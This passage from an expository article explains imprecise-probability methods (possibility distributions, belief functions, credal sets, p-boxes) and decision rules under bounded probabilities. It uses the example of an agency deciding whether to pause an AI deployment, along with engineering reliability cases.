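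To express complete ignorance, the assessor gives every outcome a possibility of 1, so the bounds are vacuous and the partition problem does not arise. With complete knowledge, the assessor gives one outcome a possibility of 1 and the rest 0. For partial knowledge, Dubois and Prade advise giving every outcome the highest possibility the evidence allows, which they call the principle of minimal specificity.

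### Rankings and numbers

In the ordinal version of the theory, only the order of the possibilities matters. The values 1, 0.3 and 0.2 then carry the same information as 1, 0.9 and 0.1. This suits a panel whose members agree that misuse is more plausible than loss of control but can't agree on how much more.

An assessor can even build the ranking from rules of thumb. Dubois and Prade (2015) explain in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* that "if *A*, then generally *B*" means that the most plausible case of *A* with *B* ranks above the most plausible case of *A* without *B*. A consistent set of such rules, combined with minimal specificity, ranks all the outcomes. However, a ranking sets no limits on probabilities, so an assessor cannot use it to judge whether a catastrophe is likely enough to justify an expensive safeguard.

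The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn grades disbelief in whole numbers, with 0 for anything that a person does not disbelieve. In *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, he presents this system, called ranking theory, as one of several alternatives to probability that began with Shackle. Dubois and Prade describe how a disbelief of *k* can stand for a very small probability of around 10⁻ᵏ. If two events have probabilities of around 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷, the probability that at least one of them happens is still around 10⁻³, so taking the maximum of the two gives nearly the same result as adding them.

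In the numerical version, Π(*A*) and N(*A*) are upper and lower probabilities. A possibility distribution describes the credal set of all probability distributions with P(*A*) ≤ Π(*A*) for every event *A*. Under every distribution in this set, the chance that the truth has a possibility of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, and the same holds for any other threshold (Martin, Singer and Williams, 2025, *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression*). The conclusions of the prior-free statistical methods that Martin reviews take this form.

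Taking the maximum is a strong assumption when the possibilities are similar. Suppose there are ten separate routes to catastrophe, and the evidence limits the probability of each to 0.01. An assessor who gives each route a possibility of 0.01 also limits the probability of catastrophe as a whole to 0.01, although the ten limits add up to 0.10. To allow for that total with no reason to rank the routes, the assessor has to give each one a possibility of 0.10, which is ten times the limit set by the evidence.

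### An expert's nested ranges

Possibility distributions work well for an expert who is more confident in wide ranges than in narrow ones. Suppose we ask an expert how many years it will take until AI can do all the work of an AI research laboratory, and the expert is 40% confident in 5 to 10 years, 70% in 3 to 20 and 95% in 1 to 50.

Each confidence is a lower probability for its range, so everything outside the range has a possibility of at most 1 minus that confidence. If range *i* has confidence *λᵢ*, minimal specificity gives a date *u* the possibility

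π(*u*) = min (1 − *λᵢ*), over all ranges *i* that do not contain *u*,

or 1 if every range contains it. Dates from 5 to 10 years away therefore have a possibility of 1. The other dates between 3 and 20 years have 0.6, the remaining dates up to 50 years have 0.3, and anything outside 1 to 50 years, including "never", has 0.05.

The bounds for any event follow from these four values. For arrival in under 5 years, the highest possibility is 0.6, so the upper bound is 0.6. The opposite event includes arrival in 5 to 10 years, which has a possibility of 1, so the lower bound is 0.

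| The capability arrives | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| in under 3 years | 0 | 0.3 |
| in under 5 years | 0 | 0.6 |
| within 8 years | 0 | 1 |
| within 10 years | 0.4 | 1 |
| within 20 years | 0.7 | 1 |
| after 50 years or never | 0 | 0.05 |

The bounds for 8 years are vacuous because the expert said nothing about how the 40% is spread between years 5 and 10.

The same information can be written as a belief function whose masses lie on nested sets, each inside the next. The range of 5 to 10 years has a mass of 0.40, 3 to 20 years has 0.30, 1 to 50 years has 0.25, and the full list has the remaining 0.05. Each mass is the increase in confidence from the previous range to that one.

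If the expert gives percentiles instead of ranges, a possibility distribution loses some of that information. Suppose the expert puts 5% on arrival before year 3 and 5% on arrival after year 40. That leaves 90% for the years between, so a possibility distribution built from that range assigns a possibility of 0.10 to every year outside it. The upper probability of arrival before year 3 is then 0.10, although the expert said 0.05.

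A probability box, or p-box, can keep the percentiles. It consists of an upper and a lower curve for the probability that the capability has arrived by each date. Dubois (2019), in *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, considers p-boxes useful for asking whether a quantity passes a threshold, and possibility distributions better for asking whether it lies between two values. For example, a distribution with half its probability at year 4 and half at year 15 fits between the two curves that follow from the table, but it gives no probability to years 5 to 10, a nested range to which the expert gave at least 40%.

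Experts can also name a most likely value and a range they are confident contains the true value. If they name 10 years and a range of 0 to 30, the assessor can draw a triangle that rises from 0 at year 0 to 1 at year 10 and falls back to 0 at year 30. The triangle's probability bounds hold for every single-peaked distribution with that peak and range. For example, the probability of arrival after year 20 is at most 0.5.

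A record of years without a catastrophe also gives a possibility distribution, because likelihoods behave like possibilities when there is no prior. If the annual risk of catastrophe is *q*, the probability of *n* years without one is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This is highest at *q* = 0, where it equals 1, so the assessor can use it as the possibility of *q* without rescaling. An annual risk of 4% or more has a possibility of 0.88 after 3 such years and 0.06 after 70. As in the imprecise Dirichlet model, the result depends heavily on which years the assessor counts.

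### Ten years without the capability

Suppose ten years pass and the capability has not arrived. The expert's remaining dates have possibilities of 0.6 up to year 20, 0.3 up to year 50 and 0.05 after that, but the theory requires at least one date to have a possibility of 1. Dempster's rule, applied to a possibility distribution, divides each value by the largest, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0.08. The ordinal version of the theory has no division, so the assessor raises the largest value to 1 and leaves the others at 0.3 and 0.05.

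Updating every distribution in the credal set by Bayes' theorem gives a very different answer. One distribution that satisfies the expert's figures puts 0.95 on years 5 to 10 and 0.05 on "never", so after ten years without the capability, "never" has probability 1. Another puts 0.4 on years 5 to 10 and 0.6 on years 10 to 20, so after the same ten years, arrival by year 20 has probability 1. The bounds for each remaining period are therefore 0 and 1.

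Dubois and Prade choose between the rules according to what the distribution describes. If it summarises statistics about many cases, and the news only identifies which kind of case this is, they apply Bayes' theorem to every distribution in the set. If the news rules out some of the possibilities, they divide. An opinion about one future date fits the second description better, but the upper probability of 0.5 for arrival after year 20 still goes beyond what the expert's figures strictly imply. That bound holds only for the distributions that gave ten quiet years the highest probability those figures allow.

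### Converting probabilities into possibilities

An assessor may have a probability distribution from one source and a possibility distribution from another, and want both in the same form. To convert probabilities into possibilities, they list the outcomes from most to least probable. Each outcome's possibility is its own probability plus the probabilities of everything below it:

π(*sᵢ*) = *pᵢ* + *pᵢ*₊₁ + … + *pₙ*.

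If the probabilities are 0.85 for no catastrophe, 0.10 for misuse and 0.05 for loss of control, the possibilities are 1, 0.15 and 0.05. Outcomes with equal probabilities get equal possibilities.

The seemingly simpler method of dividing every probability by the largest can fail to give an upper bound. Here it gives 1, 0.12 and 0.06, so the possibility of catastrophe would be 0.12, less than its probability of 0.15. The first conversion avoids this error but still loses information, since it replaces the exact probability of misuse, 0.10, with bounds of 0 and 0.15.

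Dubois and Prade use a more cautious conversion when the probabilities come from a person and not from data. Someone who must name a single betting rate may know much less than that number suggests. They assume that the person really holds a belief function and has shared each mass equally among the outcomes in its set. They then look for the least informative belief function that would have produced the stated figures. It always turns out to be a possibility distribution, given by

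π(*sᵢ*) = Σ min(*pᵢ*, *pⱼ*), summed over all outcomes *j*.

The three possibilities are now 1, 0.25 and 0.15. For a yes/no question, this method doubles any probability below one half. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median probability of 2% for a catastrophe by 2050, which becomes a range from 0 to 4%.

That range looks far too narrow for such an uncertain forecast. It follows from the assumption of equal sharing, which few forecasters would say they use. The result also depends on how the assessor lists the outcomes, which is the partition problem again. A probability of 0.15 for catastrophe gives an upper bound of 0.30 when the list has two outcomes, but only 0.25 when the list divides catastrophe into misuse at 0.10 and loss of control at 0.05.

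### Minimum or product

To combine two possibility distributions, an assessor can take the smaller of the two values for each outcome. This gives the most cautious distribution in which no value exceeds the one either source gave. If two experts each give no catastrophe a possibility of 1 and catastrophe 0.42, the combined values are also 1 and 0.42. An expert who repeats another doesn't change the result, so this method avoids the double counting that Dempster's rule allows. The disadvantage is that the possibility of catastrophe also stays at 0.42 when five experts reach that value independently.

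Dubois and Prade multiply the values from independent sources instead of taking the minimum, in agreement with Dempster's rule. Multiplying the two experts' values lowers the possibility of catastrophe to 0.18. The minimum is the safer choice when nobody knows how much the experts' opinions overlap.

Neither method resolves a serious conflict between experts. Suppose a third expert gives catastrophe a possibility of 1 and no catastrophe 0.3. Taking the minimum of these and the first expert's values gives 0.42 for catastrophe and 0.3 for no catastrophe, so neither outcome is fully possible any more. Dividing both values by 0.42 raises the larger one back to 1, but this kind of rescaling can bring back the paradox of the two doctors. If each doctor considers their own diagnosis fully possible, the other's impossible and a tumour possible to degree 0.01, the minimum is 0.01 for a tumour and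 0 for the other two diagnoses. Dividing by 0.01 then makes the tumour certain.

An assessor who thinks at least one doctor is right can take the larger value for each disease. Meningitis and concussion then both have a possibility of 1 and the tumour stays at 0.01, which is a much more sensible result.

### Why a yes/no question loses a bound

In the table of the expert's dates, every event has either a lower bound of 0 or an upper bound of 1. This is true of every possibility distribution, because some outcome must have a possibility of 1. If that outcome is part of the event, the event's upper bound is 1; otherwise, its lower bound is 0.

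The running example, with bounds of 0.02 and 0.42 for catastrophe, is not a possibility distribution, which needs nested sets. Its masses of 0.02 on catastrophe and 0.58 on no catastrophe lie on disjoint sets. The assessor can make the sets nested by moving the 0.02 to the uncommitted part. No catastrophe then has a possibility of 1, catastrophe has a possibility of 0.42, and the bounds for catastrophe become 0 and 0.42. Moving the 0.58 instead would keep the lower bound but give a much wider range, from 0.02 to 1.

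The range has grown by only 0.02, but that 0.02 represented all the evidence that a catastrophe would happen. An assessor who had found no such evidence would report the same range, 0 to 0.42. This doesn't affect someone who needs only an upper bound, but it is the most important limit of possibility theory for AI catastrophe, because much of the public argument is about whether there is any good evidence of danger at all.

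The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen would not have called this a defect. He studied proof in court and held that a claim and its denial cannot both be provable to any degree, because the evidence would then be inconsistent. His rule suits a single consistent witness, like the expert with nested ranges, but it is less suitable for an assessment that gathers evidence from sceptics and pessimists, because readers need to see their disagreement.

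An assessor can keep both bounds by using two possibility distributions. One gives catastrophe a possibility of 0.42 and no catastrophe a possibility of 1, and the other gives them possibilities of 1 and 0.98. Together they limit the probability of catastrophe to between 0.02 and 0.42. Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008) show in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* that such a pair is equivalent to a generalised p-box.

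It also helps to ask about a quantity, such as the date or the death toll, instead of a yes/no question. Each event still has a lower bound of 0 or an upper bound of 1, but the bounds on several events together are quite informative, as in the table of dates.

### How the frameworks fit together

Destercke and colleagues compare frameworks by the credal sets they can describe. One framework is a special case of another if the second can describe every credal set that the first can.

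Single-number probability distributions and possibility distributions are both special cases of belief functions. In a single-number probability distribution, each mass lies on an individual outcome, so belief and plausibility are equal. In a possibility distribution, the masses lie on nested sets of outcomes, each contained in the next. A belief function is of both kinds only when one outcome is certain.

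Belief functions are in turn special cases of lower probabilities. Suppose one of three companies will be the first to build a certain AI system, and we know only that none of them has a probability above 0.5. Each company then has a lower probability of 0, and each pair has a lower probability of 0.5. A belief function with these values would have to give each pair a mass of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Since all the masses must sum to 1, the set of all three companies would need a mass of −0.5, but a belief function's masses cannot be negative.

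Credal sets are more general still, because some contain information that the bounds on events leave out, as the coin of unknown weighting showed.

For a single yes/no question, most of this hierarchy disappears. Any pair of bounds corresponds to exactly one set of masses, with the lower bound assigned to "yes", 1 minus the upper bound assigned to "no", and the gap between the bounds left uncommitted. Belief functions and convex credal sets can therefore express the same ranges for the probability of catastrophe, while possibility distributions and single probabilities can express only some of them.

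| | Catastrophe | Keeps | Loses | Size with ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 0.22, with the 0.40 split equally | A simple figure for calculations | The size of the uncommitted part | 10 probabilities |
| Possibility distribution | 0 to 0.42 | The upper bound | The 0.02 of support for catastrophe | 10 possibilities |
| Belief function | 0.02 to 0.42 | Both bounds and the weights behind them | Nothing in this example | Up to 1,023 masses |
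| Credal set | 0.02 to 0.42 | Both bounds | The reading of the weights as evidence | Up to 3,628,800 corner distributions |

The hierarchy covers only what each framework can describe at one moment. Belief functions and credal sets can start from the same bounds and give different results after new evidence, as in the three prisoners problem. Dubois also warns that it is not always clear how to translate an idea from one framework into another. For example, a mass has an obvious meaning as a piece of evidence but not in terms of a set of probability distributions.

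The last column of the table shows that some frameworks need far more numbers than others as the number of outcomes grows. With *n* outcomes, a possibility distribution needs only *n* numbers. A belief function can have a mass on each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of outcomes. A credal set defined by lower probabilities needs up to 2ⁿ − 2 of them and can have as many as *n*! corners, which are distributions that are not averages of other distributions in the set.

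Dubois considers belief functions a good compromise between expressiveness and tractability. An analyst can draw a set at random, with probability equal to its mass, calculate the range of results for that set, and repeat. Dubois notes that general credal sets do not allow this method.

With two outcomes, each of the four frameworks needs at most three numbers, so saving effort is a poor reason to choose a possibility distribution for a single yes/no question. The savings start to matter in larger models. A model with 20 yes/no steps has 1,048,576 possible outcomes, and nobody could list a mass for every set of them.

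## Choosing an action when the probability is only bounded

Suppose an agency has to decide whether to pause the deployment of a new AI system. Pausing causes a loss of 1 unit and removes the risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 100. The agency uses the sceptics' 0.001 and the concerned experts' 0.25 as bounds on *p*, the probability of catastrophe. Continuing has an expected loss of 100*p*, which is between 0.1 and 25. Pausing is better than continuing if *p* is above 0.01 and worse if it is below.

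The choice is difficult only because this threshold lies inside the range. An agency with bounds of 0.02 and 0.42 would pause, since every probability between them is above 0.01. If a catastrophe cost over 1,000 times as much as the pause, the agency should pause even on the sceptics' figure. If it cost less than 4 times as much, the agency should not pause even on the concerned experts' figure. Between those two ratios, the agency needs a rule for acting on bounds.

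### Worst case, best case and a mixture

Under gamma-maximin, the agency calculates each option's worst expected value over the credal set (the "gamma" in the name) and picks the option for which that value is highest. Pausing has an expected loss of 1 under every distribution, while continuing has an expected loss of up to 25, so the agency pauses. This rule is less pessimistic than preparing for the worst outcome, a loss of 100. The two approaches coincide only when the bounds are vacuous.

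Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 puzzle gives Gamma-maximin some intuitive support. An urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both preferences, because the first implies a probability below 1/3 and the second implies one above 1/3. Gamma-maximin fits both, as Chandler notes in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. The worst expected winnings are $33 on red and nothing on black, but $67 on "black or yellow" and $33 on "red or yellow".

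An agency can also compare best cases, a rule called gamma-maximax. It would then continue, since 0.1 is less than 1. The Hurwicz criterion, which takes its name from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the two by giving the worst case a weight of *α* and the best case the rest. Pausing and continuing are equally good when

25*α* + 0.1(1 − *α*) = 1,

which gives *α* = 0.9/24.9, or about 0.036. The agency therefore pauses if it gives the worst case more than about 3.6% of the weight. If a catastrophe cost only 10, the figure would be about 40%. The weight describes the agency's attitude and not the world, so two agencies with identical evidence about AI can choose differently.

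### Rules that leave several options open

Other rules only remove options that are clearly worse than the rest. To see how these rules differ, suppose the agency could also order a partial pause, which causes a loss of 0.6 and halves the risk, or continue with an emergency plan, which causes a loss of 0.3 and reduces the loss in a catastrophe from 100 to 99.

| Option | Expected loss | Range | Rules that allow it |
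|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 | 1 | Gamma-maximin, E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| Continue | 100*p* | 0.1–25 | Gamma-maximax, E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| Partial pause | 0.6 + 50*p* | 0.65–13.1 | Maximality, interval dominance |
| Emergency plan | 0.3 + 99*p* | 0.40–25.05 | Interval dominance |

Under interval dominance, the agency removes an option if its lowest expected loss is greater than another option's highest. It removes nothing here, because no option's lowest expected loss is above 1, the loss from pausing.

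Under maximality, which Walley favoured, the agency removes an option if some alternative is better under every distribution. This rules out the emergency plan. The plan loses 0.3 − *p* more than continuing does, and this difference is at least 0.05 throughout the range. Interval dominance does not rule out the plan because it compares the plan under one distribution with continuing under another.

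Under E-admissibility, which Levi defended, the agency keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution. The partial pause now drops out too, because continuing is better when *p* is below 0.01 and a full pause is better when *p* is above it. At exactly 0.01, the partial pause loses 1.1 and the other two options lose 1.

Instead of the partial pause, the agency could toss a fair coin between pausing and continuing, for an expected loss of 0.5 + 50*p*, which is always 0.1 less than that of the partial pause. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, uses an argument of this kind in favour of E-admissibility. But Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, points out that under E-admissibility, whether an option is permissible depends on more than pairwise comparisons. The partial pause is permissible when the only alternative is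 pausing, and also when the only alternative is continuing, but not when both are available. The coin toss explains why, since it requires both alternatives. However, an agency could hardly settle its policy by tossing a coin, and without that option the case against the partial pause is weaker.

With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree, and in the original pause example both leave the choice open. Troffaes also proves that an option with the best worst case is always maximal but may not be E-admissible. In his example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and one of six options is a sure gain of 2.35. The sure gain has the best worst case, but at every probability in the range some other option has a higher expected gain.

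Narrowing the bounds may remove options that maximality, E-admissibility or interval dominance leaves open, but it never adds any. If research raised the lower bound above 0.01, all three rules would leave only the full pause. Reducing the upper bound from 0.25 to 0.05 would narrow the range far more but would not settle the choice, because the 0.01 threshold would still lie inside the range.

### Deciding with a possibility distribution

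Dubois and Prade proposed an optimistic and a pessimistic criterion for people who have a possibility distribution. The agency first rates how good each outcome is on a scale from 0 to 1. Here, catastrophe gets 0, a safe world after paying for the pause gets 0.99, and a safe world without a pause gets 1. If *u*(*s*) is the rating that an option yields in outcome *s*, then

pessimistic value = min over *s* of max(1 − π(*s*), *u*(*s*)),

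optimistic value = max over *s* of min(π(*s*), *u*(*s*)).

The pessimistic value is low if some outcome is both bad and fairly possible, and the optimistic value is high if some outcome is both good and fairly possible. A possibility distribution can't represent the lower bound of 0.001, so the agency gives catastrophe a possibility of 0.25 and no catastrophe a possibility of 1. Continuing then has a pessimistic value of 0.75 and an optimistic value of 1, while both values are 0.99 for pausing. A pessimist therefore pauses and an optimist continues, which matches the choices under gamma-maximin and gamma-maximax respectively.

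Both criteria need only comparisons, so they also work with rankings. However, the agency has to compare degrees of possibility with degrees of value, which is a strange comparison to make. If it rated the outcome of pausing at 0.7 instead of 0.99, the pessimist would continue. The criteria also ignore some real improvements. Suppose loss of control has a possibility of 0.25 and misuse has 0.2. A safeguard that made misuse impossible would leave the pessimistic value of continuing at 0.75, so the pessimist would see no reason to adopt it.

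### Who decides the worst case?

An agency that uses gamma-maximin judges each action by its lowest expected value across the distributions in the agency's set. With an upper bound of 0.25, it would pay up to 25 to remove the risk. If it added a committee member who shared Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%, it would pay up to 99.99, however many sceptics were also on the committee. Mogensen objects that rationality does not require "such extreme pessimism", although it may permit it.

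The edge of the agency's set of distributions is vague, which is a problem for a defender who replies that the agency should take every distribution in the set seriously because the evidence rules none of them out. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, an online essay, argues that the inclusion of the outlying distributions depends most on where someone arbitrarily draws the line.

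Outliers matter under maximality too, because a single member can block a preference. If everyone else on the committee puts the probability of catastrophe above 0.02, one sceptic who puts it at 0.001 makes continuing permissible. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's reliability threshold would remove some outliers before the agency applies the worst-case rule, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

Gamma-maximin is also a less clear guide when the precaution has unprecedented risks of its own. For example, a less careful developer might take the lead during a pause and cause a catastrophe of the same size. Suppose one committee member assigns catastrophe a probability of 0.25 if the agency continues and 0.02 if it pauses, while another assigns 0.001 and 0.30.

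| Expected loss | Continue | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Member who fears deployment | 25 | 3 |
| Member who fears the pause | 0.1 | 31 |
| Worst case | 25 | 31 |

The agency now continues because one member's 25 is lower than another member's 31, although neither member gives both figures. Lowering the 0.30 to 0.20 would reduce the 31 to 21 and reverse the decision, and nobody has good evidence for either number. If the bounds on both risks are vacuous, the worst cases are 100 and 101, so the precaution's known loss of 1 determines the choice. Worst-case reasoning therefore reliably supports a precaution only when people have good reason to think the precaution itself is safe.

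### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that there is no acceptable way to act on bounds. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow runs from 0.1 to 0.8, and you care only about money. Someone offers you two bets in quick succession, and you know about both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both gains you $5 whatever the weather, so refusing both seems foolish.

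If you have a single probability, you never refuse both bets, because A is worth taking below 0.6 and B above 0.4. With bounds of 0.1 and 0.8, either bet on its own might be better or worse than not betting, so maximality and E-admissibility both allow you to refuse A and then refuse B. You would then miss a sure gain, the reverse of accepting a sure loss in a Dutch book.

Elga considers several ways to prevent this. One is to bet as if your probability were the midpoint, 0.45, so that a ticket paying $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to you. But if your evidence can justify such an exact price, it can presumably justify an exact probability too.

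You could also narrow your range to between 0.6 and 0.8 after refusing A, so that you then accept B, but you would be changing your mind about the weather because of a bet, without new evidence. Or you could plan to accept B if you refuse A. Elga replies that when B is offered, your beliefs and the money at stake are the same as if nobody had offered you A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to keep to the plan.

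Gamma-maximin avoids the problem if you look ahead. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works out the worst expected gain for each combination:

| | Accept B | Refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting A | $5 | −$5 |
| After refusing A | −$7.50 | $0 |

You can foresee that you will accept B if you have accepted A and refuse it if you have refused A. You are therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so you accept both bets. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012). Chandler proves that gamma-maximin never leads you to refuse both bets, whatever your bounds, provided you are certain that your opinion about rain will stay the same and that you will choose rationally later. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance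 still allow you to refuse both.

Elga's correction adds that gamma-maximin can require people to pay to avoid information, as in White's painted coin example. Suppose a bet wins $15 if the coin landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails. Before you look at the coin, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2 and the bet is worth $2.50. After you look, your bounds for heads are 0 and 1, so the worst expected result is a loss of $10 and you refuse the bet. If you foresee this, you will pay up to $2.50 not to look. This is a serious defect in a rule for an agency that should be commissioning research.

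Mahtani doubts that people who have only bounds on a probability can look ahead in this way. She argues that when the price of a bet falls inside their range, they decide on a whim, like someone guessing whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets, so they cannot predict what they will do about B. This is plausible for individuals, but an agency could make its later choices much easier to predict by publishing its bounds and decision rule beforehand.

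Other defenders accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Levi did, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar defence by Bradley and Steele. The encyclopedia adds that anyone who cannot rank two goods faces similar trouble over a series of choices, and that this is a poor reason to conclude that people can rank all goods. The comparison is a convincing defence of imprecise beliefs, because evidence can be vague even when that makes it hard to act on, as in Elga's bets. But refusing both bets still means missing the $5, and an agency has to guard against similar losses.

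### Starting a pause and abandoning it

The pause example can produce such a loss. Suppose the pause has two halves, each with a loss of 0.5, and removes the risk only if the agency completes both. After the first half, the agency can finish the pause, losing another 0.5, or abandon it and face an expected loss of 100*p*. The threshold for *p* is now 0.005, which is still inside the range, so maximality allows either choice.

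An agency may therefore start the pause, intending to finish it, and then give up. Its expected loss is then 0.5 + 100*p*, which is 0.5 more than if it had never started, whatever *p* is. An agency with a single fixed probability would avoid this, because it starts only if *p* is above 0.01, and once it has started it has an even stronger reason to finish.

The obvious remedy is to compare whole plans at the start. "Start and then abandon" is worse than "never start" under every distribution, so maximality rules it out. Elga would ask why the agency should keep to its plan halfway through, when it faces the same choice as an agency newly offered a complete pause for 0.5. This question is hard for a person who cares only about money, but easier for a public body, because breaking an announced plan can damage its credibility and disrupt the companies that relied on it. A public body cares about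 these consequences, but Elga's argument excludes them by assumption.

### When the bounds leave the choice open

Jon Williamson also objects that credal sets lead to paralysis, since a person may be unable to choose even between heads and tails on a coin of unknown weighting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that credal sets are meant to represent such indecision.

That answers the objection as a point about belief, but an agency still has to act. If it postpones its decision while the system is already in use, it has in effect chosen to continue. A rule that permits both options can therefore favour whichever is the default. A second test can help choose between them. Levi first removed the options that are not E-admissible, then applied a test based on the agent's values. If the agency's second test is to choose the remaining option with the best worst case, it pauses. But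 Bradley, who discussed several of these rules and their application to climate decisions, describes his conclusions as largely negative, because decisions under such severe uncertainty are bound to be difficult.

Mogensen shows that the problem becomes much worse when people count the long-run effects of their actions. He compares a charity that grants seriously ill children's wishes, at about $7,500 each, with one that seems obviously better because it saves a young child's life for about $4,500 by distributing bed nets against malaria.

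But saving lives also affects the size of the population, which may grow because more children survive or shrink because parents then choose to have fewer. Either change could affect the environment and the pace of innovation, and through them the risk of human extinction. The effect on that risk would be minute, but so many future lives may be at stake that it could still outweigh everything else. If the evidence allows probability distributions under which the nets do slightly more long-run harm than good, maximality doesn't require anyone to prefer the nets.

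Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness, and Mogensen suspects that it extends to efforts to prevent extinction, including extinction from AI, because nobody can observe whether such efforts improve the distant future. In the pause example, suppose the long-run future is worth a billion units. Under some distributions in the set, pausing reduces the chance of losing that future by one in a million, and under others it increases the chance by the same amount. The expected value of pausing then rises or falls by 1,000 units, far more than the 25 at stake before, so even an exact probability of near-term catastrophe would not settle the choice.

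Mogensen admits that he cannot prove a rational person's set must be so wide, and that his argument relies largely on intuition. He claims only that nobody has ruled out maximality, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right. An agency could avoid cluelessness by counting only effects within its legal remit or the next few decades. This seems reasonable for a regulator, but it leaves out the effects that matter most on Mogensen's account.

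### Options that work under many models

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making tools for problems in which people cannot agree on one model. Analysts test each policy in many models and look for a policy that does acceptably well in most of them. The underlying principle is robust satisficing. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) describe it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then seeking the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances.

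Suppose the agency can tolerate an expected loss of up to 5. Pausing loses 1 in every model, while continuing is tolerable only in models where *p* is at most 0.05, so the agency pauses. Unlike under gamma-maximin, it makes no difference whether the highest probability in any model is 0.25 or 0.9999.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines whether robust satisficing implicitly depends on probabilities. The choice between continuing and pausing illustrates the worry. If the models are evenly spaced between 0.001 and 0.25, continuing is tolerable in about 20% of them. If they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies *p* by the same amount, continuing is tolerable in about 71%. Choosing the spacing is therefore much like choosing a prior. The spacing doesn't matter here, because pausing is tolerable in every model, but it could decide the result if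 pausing were intolerable in some of them.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for a good-enough result instead of the best one. The tolerance can have odd effects. If the agency tolerates a loss of only 0.5, pausing fails in every model, but continuing succeeds in those where *p* is at most 0.005. This stricter standard would therefore lead the agency to continue and risk an expected loss of 25.

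The philosopher Casey Helgeson observes that philosophers and policy analysts have developed these ideas in largely separate literatures. The ideas are also not standard in everyday risk management. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) reviews the methods that risk managers commonly use, but leaves imprecise probability and Robust Decision Making out of its main classification and treats them as complementary approaches.

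Robust Decision Making is perhaps most useful for improving the options, because analysts can look at where a policy fails and then revise it. For example, the agency could continue but monitor the system and pause if a warning sign appears. Suppose that monitoring costs 0.2, and that the sign appears in time in 90% of the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe and in 10% of the others. The expected loss is then

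0.2 + *p*(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) + (1 − *p*)(0.1 × 1) = 0.3 + 10.8*p*.

This is between 0.31 and 3.0, so it is tolerable in every model, and it is less than the loss of 1 from pausing immediately if *p* is below about 0.065. A strict follower of gamma-maximin would still pause immediately, because a loss of 1 is less than the new option's highest expected loss of 3.0. The new option's expected loss also depends heavily on how often the warning sign appears. If it appeared in only half of the cases that lead to catastrophe, the highest expected loss would rise to 12.9. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often a warning would come in time.

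## Use in engineering

An engineer designing a new spacecraft part has no record of its failures, much as an agency has no record of AI catastrophes. Tests help, but showing that a part rarely fails takes many of them. After ten tests without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 0.26. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Crespo, Kenny and Giesy note in *The NASA Langley Multidisciplinary Uncertainty Quantification Challenge* that NASA's missions involve safety-critical systems for which quantitative data can be very sparse.

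Risk analysts usually handle uncertain parameters with Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a value for each parameter from a probability distribution, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. *Whereof one cannot speak*, by Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, reports the common criticism that these distributions are often unavailable. Ferson had already argued in *What Monte Carlo methods cannot do* (1996) that the method needs either a lot of data or assumptions in place of data. For example, an engineer who knows only that a part's strength lies between two values has to assume a distribution between them to run the simulation.

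### Ranges and distributions in one model

In *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) propose using probability theory for quantities that vary and interval arithmetic for unknown quantities. Suppose a bracket made of a new alloy fails if the highest load in its lifetime exceeds its strength. Engineers know from long experience with similar machines how often each peak load occurs, but the bracket's strength could be anything from 55 to 70 units. They subtract each peak load from both ends of the strength range to get a range for the bracket's safety margin.

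| Peak load | Probability | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 15 to 30 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 5 to 20 |
| 60 | 0.2 | −5 to 10 |

The bracket fails if the margin is negative, which can happen only at a load of 60, so the probability of failure is between 0 and 0.2. If the engineer assumed that all strengths from 55 to 70 were equally likely, the answer would be 0.2 × 5/15, or about 0.07. A reader could not tell from that figure that the 0.2 came from load records and the 5/15 only from an assumption about the alloy.

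The engineer can calculate similar bounds for every other margin. For example, the probability that the margin is 10 or less is at least 0.2, because the last row lies wholly below that value, and at most 0.5, because the second row might. Plotting all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds gives the two curves of a p-box. If *X* is the uncertain quantity, the curves satisfy

*F*₁(*x*) ≤ P(*X* ≤ *x*) ≤ *F*₂(*x*) for every value *x*.

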